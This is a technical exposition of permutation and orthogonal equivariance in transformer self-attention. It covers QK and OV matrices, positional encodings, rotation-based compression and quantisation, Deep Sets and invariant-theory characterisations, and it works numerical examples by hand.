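# Permutation and orthogonal equivariance in transformers: what they require of attention weights, what they cost and what they gain

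## Attention, symmetry groups and the meaning of equivariance

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a collection of vectors, called tokens, and updates them layer by layer. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. It usually stands for a square patch of pixels in an image model and an atom in a model of molecules. Each layer has an attention part, which updates each token using information from the others, and a feed-forward part, in which a small network processes each token separately.

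Many transformer tasks have a known symmetry. For example, the energy of a molecule does not depend on the order in which its atoms are listed or on the direction in which it points. The forces on the atoms do depend on direction, and when the molecule rotates, they rotate with it. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, as with these forces. The transformations that matter most for transformers are reordering the tokens and rotating or reflecting the space in which the token vectors lie. A designer can build either symmetry into a network or let the network learn it in training, and in both cases the symmetry limits which attention weights a layer can have. We need the exact attention formula and a few terms from group theory to work out how strict these limits are, which functions they exclude and whether the benefits outweigh that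 loss.

### One attention head, then several

The tokens are vectors x_1, …, x_n in a D-dimensional embedding space, and they form the rows of an n × D matrix X. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices W_q, W_k and W_v each map a token to a shorter vector of length d_h, the head dimension, and the output matrix W_o maps back from length d_h to length D. The head updates token i as follows.

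1. It computes a score for every token j, the inner product of the query of i with the key of j: s_ij = (W_q x_i)ᵀ(W_k x_j) = x_iᵀ M x_j, where M = W_qᵀW_k.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It takes the weighted sum of the tokens, Σ_j a_ij x_j.
4. It multiplies the result by R = W_o W_v.

The matrix M is the QK matrix, and it settles how much each token attends to each other token. R is the OV matrix, and it settles what an attended token contributes. Both have size D × D, though their rank cannot exceed d_h. For all tokens at once, with softmax applied to each row, the head computes

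f(X) = softmax(X M Xᵀ) X Rᵀ.

Most implementations also divide the scores by √d_h. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, absorb that constant into the query and key weights, which loses nothing and keeps the formulas short. A layer with H heads adds up their outputs:

f(X) = Σ_h softmax(X M_h Xᵀ) X R_hᵀ.

The four weight matrices of a head enter this formula only through M_h and R_h, so different weights can give the same head. For example, multiplying W_q by any invertible matrix B and W_k by the transposed inverse of B leaves the product M unchanged. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) treats such changes, together with renumbering the heads, as the symmetry group of multi-head attention. Conditions on M and R do not depend on how these matrices are factored, whereas conditions on W_q or W_k alone would.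 Some ambiguity remains when several heads share the same QK matrix and so form a head cluster. These heads all use the same attention weights, so only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A group of symmetries is a collection of invertible transformations that contains the inverse of each member and the composition of any two. A group action is a rule for how each member transforms some kind of object, such that applying two members in turn has the same effect as applying their composition. For example, the rotations of the plane by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group that acts on points. The 90-degree rotation sends (a, b) to (−b, a), and applying it twice gives (−a, −b), the same result as the 180-degree rotation, as the rule requires. The orbit of an object is the set of all objects the group can transform it into. The orbit of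 (1, 0) under these rotations is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves the output unchanged, and equivariant if the output transforms in a corresponding way. Rotating a triangle doesn't change its area, which is therefore invariant under rotation, but it rotates the centroid too, which is therefore equivariant. If a group element g acts on inputs by ρ_in(g) and on outputs by ρ_out(g), a function f is equivariant when f(ρ_in(g)X) = ρ_out(g)f(X) for every g and every X. Invariance is the special case in which ρ_out(g) is the identity for every g.

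The permutation group S_n consists of all n! reorderings of n items, so S_3 has six members. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying the token matrix X by P to get PX reorders its rows, which are the tokens. The orthogonal group O(d) consists of all d × d matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. These are the rotations and reflections of d-dimensional space that fix the origin, and they preserve lengths and angles. The rotations have determinant 1 and form the group SO(d). For example, SO(2) contains the 90-degree rotation of the plane but not the reflection (a, b) → (a, −b). An orthogonal matrix Q sends each token x to Qx, so it sends X to XQᵀ.

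P acts on the left of X and Q on the right. The side matters because permutation matrices are also orthogonal. Multiplying X on the right by a D × D permutation matrix reorders the coordinates within every token, which is an orthogonal transformation of the embedding space and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the inner products between all pairs of tokens. For the tokens (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Applying an orthogonal matrix Q to every token does not change the Gram matrix, since XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ, so it is invariant under O(D). Reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix P reorders its rows and columns in the same way, giving P(XXᵀ)Pᵀ, so it is equivariant under S_n.

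The commutant of a group action is the set of matrices A that commute with every matrix of the action, so that Aρ(g) = ρ(g)A for every g. A linear map x → Ax is equivariant exactly when A is in the commutant. For the four rotations of the plane, the commutant consists of the matrices with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The identity matrix has this form, but diag(1, 0), which keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, does not.

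### Three tokens worked by hand

As an example, suppose one head has M = R = I and the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Because M = I, the scores are inner products of the tokens, so token 1 has scores 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 2.718, which add up to 6.437, and dividing by this sum gives the weights 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422. The output for token 1 is the weighted sum of the tokens, (0.845, 0.578).

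Rotating all three tokens by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Rotation preserves inner products, so the scores and weights stay the same. The output becomes (−0.578, 0.845), which is the old output rotated by 90 degrees. Replacing M by diag(1, 0) breaks this equivariance, because the score of two tokens is then the product of their first coordinates. The rotation makes the first coordinate of token 1 zero, so all its scores become zero and its weights change.

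| QK matrix M | Tokens | Scores of token 1 | Weights of token 1 | Output for token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | original | 1, 0, 1 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | (0.845, 0.578) |
| I | rotated | 1, 0, 1 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | (−0.578, 0.845) |
| diag(1, 0) | original | 1, 0, 1 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | (0.845, 0.578) |
| diag(1, 0) | rotated | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (−0.667, 0.667) |

The two heads give token 1 the same output on the original tokens and different outputs after the rotation. With diag(1, 0), token 1 then attends uniformly, and its output is not the rotated version of its original output. Equivariance has to hold for every input, so this one failure is enough to show that the head with diag(1, 0) is not equivariant.

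The second head is still permutation equivariant. If we reorder the tokens as (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), the token (1, 0) moves to second place. Its scores are now 0, 1 and 1, which give weights of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. Its output is still (0.845, 0.578), but this output is now in second place too.

### Where ordinary transformers have these symmetries

That last result holds in general. Reordering the tokens turns the score matrix XMXᵀ into P(XMXᵀ)Pᵀ. Softmax works row by row, so if A is the original weight matrix, the new one is PAPᵀ. The output is then PAPᵀPXRᵀ = P(AXRᵀ), the old output in the new order. The argument does not depend on M or R, so attention without position information is permutation equivariant for any weights. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) proves this in a similar way for a single attention layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*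 (2026) extends the result to a whole network by induction over the layers. Feed-forward networks and normalisation preserve the property because they handle one token at a time. Some papers call it permutation invariance, which is accurate for a single token, since its output does not depend on how the other tokens are arranged, but the correct term for the layer as a whole is equivariance.

In *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues tested permutation equivariance on trained models. They shuffled the tokens entering ViT-Base, an image classifier, and restored the order before the final classification step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.65% with and without the shuffle. The model had added position information to the tokens before the shuffle, so the test covers only the stack of layers; the complete classifier does depend on where each patch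 sits in the image. For the language model BERT, they used a small two-layer version because the padding mask in the widely used Hugging Face implementation breaks the symmetry.

Word order matters in language, so designers deliberately add position information to transformers. The original transformer adds a fixed vector p_i to the token in position i. If E is the matrix of these vectors, the layers receive PX + E after a reordering, whereas equivariance would require P(X + E). Later designs make the score depend on the difference i − j between two positions. Some do this with an added term. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that only the difference between the angles affects their inner product. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) classifies absolute encodings as preserving only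 trivial equivariance, and relative and rotary encodings as preserving equivariance to shifts, i → i + k, because a shift leaves every difference i − j unchanged.

A causal mask breaks permutation symmetry even without positional encoding. Models that generate text use this mask so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai et al., 2019) proves that masked attention is not permutation equivariant. In the three-token example with M = R = I and a mask, the token (1, 0) in first place can attend only to itself, so its output is (1, 0). If it swaps places with the second token, it also attends to (0, 1), with weight 0.269, and its output becomes (0.731, 0.269). *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques et al., 2025) describes the mask as an assumed total order on the tokens and proves that masked attention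 remains equivariant to shifts. But shifts need positions beyond the original n. The identity is the only reordering of n fixed positions that preserves a total order, so a mask generally leaves no other symmetry in S_n.

A masked network's ability to detect token order depends on its depth. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, notes that one masked layer gives the last token the same output for any order of the tokens before it, since the last token attends to all of them. Two layers are enough to tell the orders apart. In the example, the first layer turns the first two tokens into (1, 0) and (0.269, 0.731) in the original order, and into (0, 1) and (0.731, 0.269) after the swap, so the third token attends to different vectors in the second layer. Irie recalls that language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers already performed well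 without positional encodings in 2019, although two later groups measured a slight loss from leaving them out. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) also reports that such models store position information.

Transformer layers are not generally equivariant to rotations. Rotating the tokens by Q changes the score from x_iᵀMx_j to x_iᵀQᵀMQx_j, and a trained M need not satisfy QᵀMQ = M. The feed-forward part usually isn't equivariant either, because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately and so depends on the choice of axes. Another obstacle lies outside the layers, since a language model looks up each token's vector in a fixed table and the task itself is tied to that table.

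Ma and Ying (2022), in *Why self-attention is Natural for Sequence-to-Sequence Problems?*, illustrate this last point with arithmetic. Suppose a function maps "2+1" to "3" and "2−1" to "1". Give each of the twelve symbols its own axis in a 12-dimensional space, with plus on the first axis and minus on the second, and let Q swap those two axes. Q is orthogonal, and it turns "2+1" into "2−1" but leaves the vector for "3" unchanged. An orthogonally equivariant function that returns "3" for "2+1" would therefore have to return "3" for "2−1" as well, so the correct function is not orthogonally equivariant, whatever architecture is used to compute it.

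### Rotating the embedding and changing the weights to match

Yet it seems odd that the choice of axes should matter. Had the designer put minus on the first axis and plus on the second, training could have produced an equally good model. Ma and Ying resolve the puzzle by separating two statements, which with tokens as rows read

f(XQᵀ) = f(X)Qᵀ and f_Q(XQᵀ) = f(X)Qᵀ.

The first is equivariance, a property of one function with fixed weights. In the second, f_Q is a different function that performs the equivalent computation in the rotated embedding. Ma and Ying treat the weights as "knowledge" expressed in the coordinates of the embedding space, so rotating the embedding means rotating the weights too.

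An attention head always has an f_Q, obtained by replacing M with QMQᵀ and R with QRQᵀ. The scores of the rotated tokens are then XQᵀ(QMQᵀ)QXᵀ = XMXᵀ, the same as before, and the output is AXRᵀQᵀ, the original output rotated. In the example, this turns diag(1, 0) into diag(0, 1), which multiplies second coordinates instead of first ones. Token 1 again has weights of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, and its output is correctly rotated to (−0.578, 0.845). The same calculation works for every M and R, trained or random. A compensated change of basis therefore doesn't restrict the weights, and being able to make one is no evidence that the model has learned a symmetry.

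The terminology in the literature blurs this distinction. Xu and colleagues use "permutation equivariance" both for shuffling tokens and for shuffling the coordinates inside every token. They make clear that the second does not hold with fixed weights, but only once each square weight matrix W becomes P⁻¹WP, with similar adjustments for biases, normalisation scales and the feed-forward matrices. With these changes, text classification accuracy stayed at 94.00% for BERT and 94.03% for GPT-2, and GPT-2's perplexity as a text generator (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) stayed at 48.55. This agreement confirms the algebra, and a network with random weights would have shown it too. Xu and colleagues propose using the permutation as a key, so that a party that holds the shuffled model without the key cannot use it effectively. This works only because the weights are not equivariant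 to the permutation. If they were, the shuffled weights would work on ordinary inputs without the key.

Compression methods use the same trick with rotations. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can apply a rotation Q to all the vectors passing between the blocks of a transformer without changing its predictions. The embedding table and every matrix at the output of a block absorb Q, while every matrix at the input of a block and the final prediction layer absorb its inverse. Because each block adds its output to the vectors it received, all blocks must use the same Q unless one inserts extra matrices to convert between bases. The nonlinear operations need no symmetry of their own because, as Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) explain in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, the input matrix cancels Q before the nonlinearity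 and the output matrix restores it afterwards.

The normalisation between blocks acts on vectors that are still rotated, so it must be equivariant too. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides each token vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This number depends only on the vector's length, which Q preserves, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). RMSNorm normally also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which does not commute with rotations, but one can first move the scale into the next weight matrix. *ConQuR* (2026) still relies on this step. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction in space, so it is not equivariant. The subtraction sends (1, 1) to (0, 0) but leaves the rotated vector (−1, 1) unchanged. SliceGPT moves the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices, leaving only an RMSNorm.

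Rotary encoding limits compensation inside a head because the matrix that rotates queries and keys must commute with the position rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that this leaves only separate rotations within d_h/2 planes, too few for its purpose. Rotating the whole embedding space by Q avoids this limit, because the query and key matrices cancel Q before the position rotations apply.

These rotations leave the predictions unchanged, but they are useful because the next step, deleting or rounding coordinates, depends on the axes. SliceGPT picks Q so that the last coordinates carry as little of the signal as possible, then deletes them. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on zero-shot tasks. The rotation is exact, so all of the loss comes from the deletion. Thrash and colleagues improve this step by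 choosing which directions to delete according to how strongly each one affects the model's output as well as the size of the signal along it. For Llama 3.2 3B at a compression level of 30%, they report a perplexity of 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the uncompressed model.

Quantisation, which rounds numbers to a few bits, loses accuracy when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, because they force a coarse grid on all the others. A suitable rotation spreads the large values across coordinates. For example, a scaled Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such matrices to store the weights and intermediate values of Llama 2 70B in 4 bits, raising perplexity by at most 0.47. Newer methods learn the rotation from data. *ThinQuant*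 (2026), for instance, fits a single rotation to the activations of all layers and undoes it only at the output. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) finds that learning the rotation has a real but modest benefit.

The two senses of rotating a model are connected, because a layer is equivariant with its weights held fixed exactly when no compensation is needed. This means that the weights QMQᵀ and QRQᵀ define the same function as M and R for every Q in the group. For a single head with nonzero R, this forces M and R into the commutant. With several heads, the weights have more freedom, since changing them this way may also carry one head into another, as the theorem of Ông and Bökman allows.

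## The form of aggregation that reordering and rotation permit

Equivariance limits the functions a layer can compute, whatever its parameters and whether or not it uses attention. The definitions alone imply that each output is a weighted sum of the input tokens, with weights that depend only on the tokens' inner products. Some attention heads have this form, but so do many functions that do not resemble attention.

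### Linear maps between positions

Suppose first that each token is a single number, so that the n tokens form a vector x, and that a layer multiplies x by an n × n matrix A. Permutation equivariance requires APx = PAx for every x, so A must commute with every permutation matrix. In terms of entries, A_ij must equal A_π(i)π(j) for every reordering π. Some reordering carries any diagonal position (i, i) to any other diagonal position, and some reordering carries any off-diagonal position to any other off-diagonal position, but no reordering carries a diagonal position to an off-diagonal one. All diagonal entries are therefore equal, and so are all off-diagonal entries. This leaves two free numbers:

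A = aI + b11ᵀ,

where 1 is the column of n ones.

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, built a network for sets on this theorem, which *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) had already stated. Maruyama (2026), in *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, proves more generally that, for any finite group that permutes positions, an equivariant linear map has one free coefficient for each orbit of pairs of positions. The count of two is a special case. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) gets the same answer by splitting x into its mean and the deviations from the mean. An equivariant linear map must multiply each part by a single factor, a + nb for the mean and a for the deviations. With a = 1 and b = −1/n, for example, the map removes the mean and turns (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3).

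When the tokens are vectors, matrices replace a and b. In the notation of *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020), the output for token i is L₁x_i + L₂Σ_{j≠i} x_j. A general linear map on 100 tokens has 10,000 such matrices, one for each pair of positions, and a permutation-equivariant one has two. It can apply a different matrix to the token itself, but must apply the same matrix to all the others. An attention head with M = 0 is a map of this kind, because all its weights are 1/n. A permutation-equivariant layer can give the other tokens unequal weights only if the weights depend on what the tokens contain, which makes the layer nonlinear.

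### Nonlinear functions of a set

If a nonlinear function f is permutation equivariant, reordering the tokens other than x_i leaves the output for x_i unchanged, and swapping two tokens swaps their outputs. Every output can therefore be written as f(X)_i = h(x_i; the other tokens), where h is the same function for every i and does not depend on the order of the other tokens.

A sum is the standard way to write a function that ignores order. Zaheer and colleagues prove that if the elements of a set come from a countable collection, every function of the set has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), called a sum decomposition, where φ acts on one element at a time and ρ acts on the total. In the proof, they number the possible elements and let φ map element c to 4⁻ᶜ. Different sets then have different totals, so ρ can recover the set from the total and return the right value.

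Such a code is no use for real-valued data because it sends neighbouring elements to unrelated numbers. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) therefore separately defines a continuous sum decomposition, in which φ and ρ are both continuous. For n numbers between 0 and 1, Zaheer and colleagues obtain one from φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, xⁿ). For example, if two numbers sum to 0.7 and their squares sum to 0.29, their product is (0.49 − 0.29)/2 = 0.1, so they are the roots of t² − 0.7t + 0.1, which are 0.2 and 0.5. The same method works for any fixed n because the sums of powers determine the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the numbers, and the roots vary continuously with the coefficients.

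Tokens are vectors, and for vectors Zaheer and colleagues prove only that functions of this form can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function. But an exact result follows from the scalar case. Let φ(x) list all products of coordinates of x up to total degree n. For every direction u, the sum Σ φ(x_k) determines the power sums of the projections uᵀx_k, and therefore the unordered collection of projections. If two collections of n vectors have the same projections in every direction, then for each u some pairing of the vectors makes the projections agree. The directions for which a given pairing works form a subspace. There are finitely many pairings, and finitely many proper subspaces cannot cover the whole space, so one pairing works for every u and the two collections are identical.

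Attention has more structure than h, because it computes a weighted sum f(X)_i = Σ_j c_ij(X) x_j. Permutation equivariance doesn't require this form, since a feed-forward layer is also equivariant to reordering and is generally not a weighted sum of tokens. Ma and Ying assume the form and ask what equivariance implies for the coefficients. They first need a coefficient matrix C that reorders along with the tokens, C(PX) = P C(X) Pᵀ, and they state that one exists. Averaging PᵀC(PX)P over all n! permutations turns any coefficient matrix for f into such a matrix, because every term gives the same f.

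With this choice, c_11 depends on tokens 2 to n without regard to their order, c_12 depends on tokens 3 to n in the same way, and every other coefficient is one of these two with the tokens renamed. Sum decompositions then give

c_ii = ρ₁(x_i, Σ_{k≠i} ψ₁(x_k, x_i)),

c_ij = ρ₂(x_i, x_j, Σ_{k≠i,j} ψ₂(x_k, x_i, x_j)) for j ≠ i.

Two functions replace the two numbers a and b of the linear case. One of them gives all the off-diagonal coefficients, and its inputs are the pair of vectors concerned and a symmetric summary of the others. Ma and Ying cite the theorem for countable collections at this point, which does not cover vectors, but the projection argument supplies the missing step for each fixed n. The functions may depend on n.

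Softmax attention fits this form. With scores s_ij = x_iᵀMx_j, the summary is the sum of exp(s_ik) over the tokens k other than i and j, and

ρ₂ = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ii) + summary).

The formula that Ma and Ying print for ρ₂ omits exp(s_ii). In the three-token example of the previous section, where token 1 has scores 1, 0 and 1, the printed formula gives token 2 a weight of 1/(1 + 2.718) = 0.269 instead of the correct 0.155. The error does not affect the argument, because x_i is an input to ρ₂, which can therefore compute the missing term.

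### Rotation keeps the output in the span of the tokens

Permutation equivariance alone does not require the output to be a weighted sum of tokens, but orthogonal equivariance does. Villar, Hogg and colleagues proved this for physical vectors such as positions and velocities in *Scalars are universal* (2021), and Ma and Ying later proved it for sequences of tokens. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to show that each output lies in the span of the input tokens. The output for any token can be written as v + u, where v is in the span and u is perpendicular to it. If u is not zero, the reflection Q = I − 2uuᵀ/‖u‖² reverses u and fixes everything perpendicular to u, including every token. The input is unchanged, so the output must still be v + u. But equivariance requires the output to become Q(v + u) = v − u, which equals v + u only if u = 0. For instance, if the tokens are (1, 0)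 and (2, 0), the reflection (a, b) → (a, −b) leaves both unchanged, so no orthogonally equivariant function can return a vector with a nonzero second coordinate for this input.

The argument requires equivariance under reflections as well as rotations. Villar and colleagues point out that, under rotations alone, the cross product of two vectors in three dimensions is also equivariant, and it is perpendicular to both vectors and so outside their span. They prove that an equivariant function can leave the span of the tokens only through generalised cross products, and only when that span has exactly one dimension less than the embedding space. A double cross product stays within the span. For example, the usual formula for the magnetic force between two charges contains v × (v_i × r), which equals (v·r)v_i − (v·v_i)r, a combination of two input vectors with inner products as coefficients.

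The second step shows that the coefficients can be computed from the Gram matrix XXᵀ alone. It uses the first fundamental theorem of invariant theory for the orthogonal group. By this theorem, a function of vectors is invariant under O(D) exactly when it is a function of their inner products, and an invariant polynomial is a polynomial in those inner products. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) credits the theorem to Hermann Weyl.

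Any function of the tokens that is invariant under O(D) depends only on their Gram matrix. To prove this, suppose two lists of tokens, X and Y, have the same Gram matrix, so that XXᵀ = YYᵀ. The map that sends each combination Σ c_i x_i to Σ c_i y_i preserves lengths, because the squared lengths are cᵀXXᵀc and cᵀYYᵀc. A combination that equals zero for X therefore also equals zero for Y, so the map is well defined. It extends to an orthogonal matrix on the whole space that carries X to Y. The two lists therefore lie in the same orbit under O(D), and an invariant function takes the same value on both.

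This proof uses the fact that only the zero vector has length zero. *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025) develops a similar decomposition for groups that preserve other products xᵀAy, for which a nonzero vector can have product zero with itself. Villar and colleagues note that nonzero light-like vectors in special relativity have this property, so the product does not distinguish them from the zero vector.

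To finish the second step, pick one list of tokens from each orbit, write the outputs for that list as combinations of its tokens, and use the same coefficients throughout the orbit. Equivariance guarantees that they are correct there. The coefficients now depend only on the orbit, hence only on the Gram matrix, and

f(X) = C(XXᵀ) X,

where C(XXᵀ) is an n × n matrix of coefficients. The converse is immediate, because rotating the tokens leaves XXᵀ alone and turns C(XXᵀ)X into C(XXᵀ)XQᵀ. The formula thus describes all orthogonally equivariant functions from n tokens to n tokens and no others. A related formula covers outputs that are matrices or higher-order tensors. In *Tensor learning with orthogonal, Lorentz, and symplectic symmetries* (2024), the building blocks for polynomial functions are products of the input vectors together with the identity matrix, and the coefficients are again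 functions of inner products.

### Dependent tokens and continuous coefficients

If the tokens are linearly independent, the function f determines the coefficients. If they are dependent, as more than D tokens always are, different coefficients can give the same output. In the three-token example, (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the attention weights 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422 give token 1 the same output, (0.845, 0.578), as the coefficients 0.845, 0.578 and 0. The second set does not add up to 1. We therefore cannot tell from the function at a single input whether its coefficients are positive or normalised.

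One natural choice is the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, f(X)X⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. These coefficients are invariant under O(D) and reorder correctly with the tokens, so they require neither a choice of representatives nor an average over permutations. However, they can jump as the tokens vary continuously. For example, suppose the tokens are (1, 0) and (1, ε), and f returns them unchanged. The coefficients for the first output are 1 and 0 for any nonzero ε, but they become ½ and ½ at ε = 0, where the two tokens coincide. The jump is avoidable in this example because the coefficients 1 and 0 work at every ε.

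For other functions, no continuous choice of coefficients exists. A simple example, with one token, is f(x) = x/√‖x‖ with f(0) = 0, which replaces the length of x by its square root. This function is continuous and orthogonally equivariant, but its only possible coefficient for nonzero x is 1/√‖x‖, which grows without bound as x approaches zero. The coefficient is 10 for a token of length 0.01 and 100 for one of length 0.0001.

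The proof can also introduce discontinuity when it picks one list of tokens from each orbit. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for O(D), this choice can be made continuously when n is at most D but not when n is greater than D. This problem is distinct from the first. For a single token, one can continuously pick the vector of the same length along the first axis, but the coefficient for the square-root function still blows up.

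Villar and colleagues use an extra vector y to show that a polynomial equivariant function can be written as a sum of tokens with polynomial coefficients. If h is one output of the function, the inner product of h(X) with y is an invariant polynomial in the tokens and y, so it is a polynomial in their inner products. It is also linear in y, so every term contains exactly one factor x_tᵀy. Collecting the terms that contain x_tᵀy gives the coefficient of x_t. Blum-Smith and Villar (2022), in *Machine learning and invariant theory*, attribute the general procedure to Malgrange and note that it also parametrises smooth equivariant maps when the group is compact, as O(D) is.

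Continuous coefficients are enough for approximation. On a bounded set of inputs, a polynomial can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Averaging the polynomial over O(D) makes it equivariant, and a general result on group averaging by Dym and colleagues implies that this preserves the approximation. The average is still a polynomial, and its coefficients are polynomials too. Softmax coefficients are smooth and bounded, so none of these difficulties arises inside an attention head. They matter only for the claim that the formula covers every equivariant function, which holds if one allows coefficients that no network would compute exactly.

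### Both symmetries in one formula

A function with both symmetries has the form C(XXᵀ)X, and its coefficient matrix can be chosen to reorder with the tokens. Villar and colleagues state this joint result and derive the condition on the coefficients by matching those on the two sides of an equation. When tokens are dependent, two sides can agree without having the same coefficients, but the average over permutations again supplies a choice that works. Writing G for the Gram matrix XXᵀ, the joint form is

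f(X)_i = α(G; i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} β(G; i, j) x_j.

Here α is a function of the Gram matrix with one token marked, and β is a function of the Gram matrix with an ordered pair of tokens marked. Neither changes when we renumber the unmarked tokens. If α and β are constants, the formula becomes the Deep Sets layer in which the matrices L₁ and L₂ are multiples of the identity.

The coefficient β(G; i, j) may depend on the whole Gram matrix. It can involve the inner product of two tokens that are neither i nor j. Attention with M = I is much more restricted, because the weights of token i depend only on row i of G. Consider these two sets of tokens in the plane:

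| Tokens | Row 1 of the Gram matrix | Inner product of tokens 2 and 3 | Attention weights of token 1 | Squared length of the sum of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 1 |

The head gives token 1 the same weights in both cases. The function that multiplies every token by the squared length of the sum of all tokens also has both symmetries, but its coefficient for token 1 falls from 5 to 1, because that squared length is the sum of all the entries of G. The symmetries therefore permit pairwise aggregation, in which each score comes from one pair of tokens, but the designer still has to choose it. A later section covers expressive power, including how much a stack of such layers can recover of what a single layer misses.

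Combining the symmetries also complicates the symmetric summary. Reordering the tokens permutes the rows and columns of G together, just as renumbering the nodes of a graph permutes the rows and columns of its adjacency matrix. Villar and colleagues remark that functions with this symmetry are much harder to characterise than functions of a plain list. Summing a function of each token k's inner products with i and j would miss the inner products among the remaining tokens, so such sums cover only some of the possible coefficients.

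Much of the full Gram matrix is redundant when tokens outnumber dimensions. Its rank is at most D, and Villar and colleagues point out that about (D + 1)n of its entries almost always determine the rest. For 1,000 points in three dimensions, that is 4,000 inner products instead of 500,500. Their selection pairs each token with itself and with the next D tokens in a circular order, and this dependence on order breaks permutation symmetry.

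The two symmetries also allow coefficients that are negative or don't add up to 1, unlike those softmax produces. Villar and colleagues prove that if a third symmetry is required, in which shifting all tokens by the same vector shifts the outputs by that vector too, the coefficients can be chosen to add up to 1 and stay the same under the shift. Softmax weights always add up to 1, but with M = I they generally change under the shift, because a shift by w adds wᵀx_j and a constant to the score of token j. Softmax weights computed from the distances ‖x_i − x_j‖ would meet both conditions. If all tokens have the same length, the scores x_iᵀx_j and −½‖x_i − x_j‖² differ only by a constant, so softmax gives the same weights for both. But a shift usually makes the lengths unequal.

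### Whether symmetry explains self-attention

Researchers disagree about how meaningful the resemblance between C(XXᵀ)X and attention is. Villar and colleagues say that their formula "might superficially resemble an attention mechanism" and stress that it comes from the theory of invariants. Ma and Ying argue that the resemblance is real, and that symmetry may partly explain why self-attention works so well on language. They start from a symmetry of language tasks, derive a general formula, and simplify it step by step until they reach attention.

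Ma and Ying begin by observing that the order of words in a vocabulary is arbitrary. In a one-hot embedding, where each word has its own axis, reordering the vocabulary permutes the axes. This supports equivariance to permutations of the coordinates. They then move to the orthogonal group, which they call "slightly larger than the permutation group". A vocabulary of 12 symbols has about 479 million permutations, whereas O(12) is a continuous family with 66 parameters. Far fewer functions are equivariant to the larger group, and the arbitrary order of the vocabulary does not justify this stronger requirement. Ma and Ying also appeal to the intuition that only the relative positions of word vectors carry meaning, which is plausible but is an assumption about the embedding.

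Exact orthogonal equivariance is too strong a requirement. As described in the previous section, it would force a calculator that returns "3" for "2+1" to return "3" for "2−1" as well. By the span result, an orthogonally equivariant function can return only combinations of the symbols in its input. In a one-hot embedding the vector for "3" is perpendicular to the vectors for "2", "+" and "1", so such a function could never return "3" even for "2+1".

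Ma and Ying repair this by giving the function a second input, a k × D matrix Z that they call knowledge. Its rows are vectors in the embedding space, and they rotate along with the tokens. The requirement becomes f(XQᵀ, ZQᵀ) = f(X, Z)Qᵀ. Stacking X and Z into one long list of vectors and applying the earlier theorem gives

f(X, Z) = C₁X + C₂Z,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on XXᵀ, XZᵀ and ZZᵀ. This is a correct corollary. The output may now be a combination of knowledge vectors as well as tokens, so "3" becomes possible.

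The repaired requirement no longer excludes any function. Take any function f₀ of the tokens, equivariant or not, and define f(X, Z) = f₀(XZᵀ)Z for D × D matrices Z. Rotating both inputs leaves XZᵀ unchanged and rotates the final factor Z, so f satisfies the requirement. Setting Z = I gives f(X, I) = f₀(X), so every function is equivariant in the repaired sense, with the coordinate axes as its knowledge. Similarly, any weights allow the compensated change of basis in the previous section. A symmetry that all functions have cannot explain why one architecture suits language better than another, so the explanation must come from the simplifications that follow.

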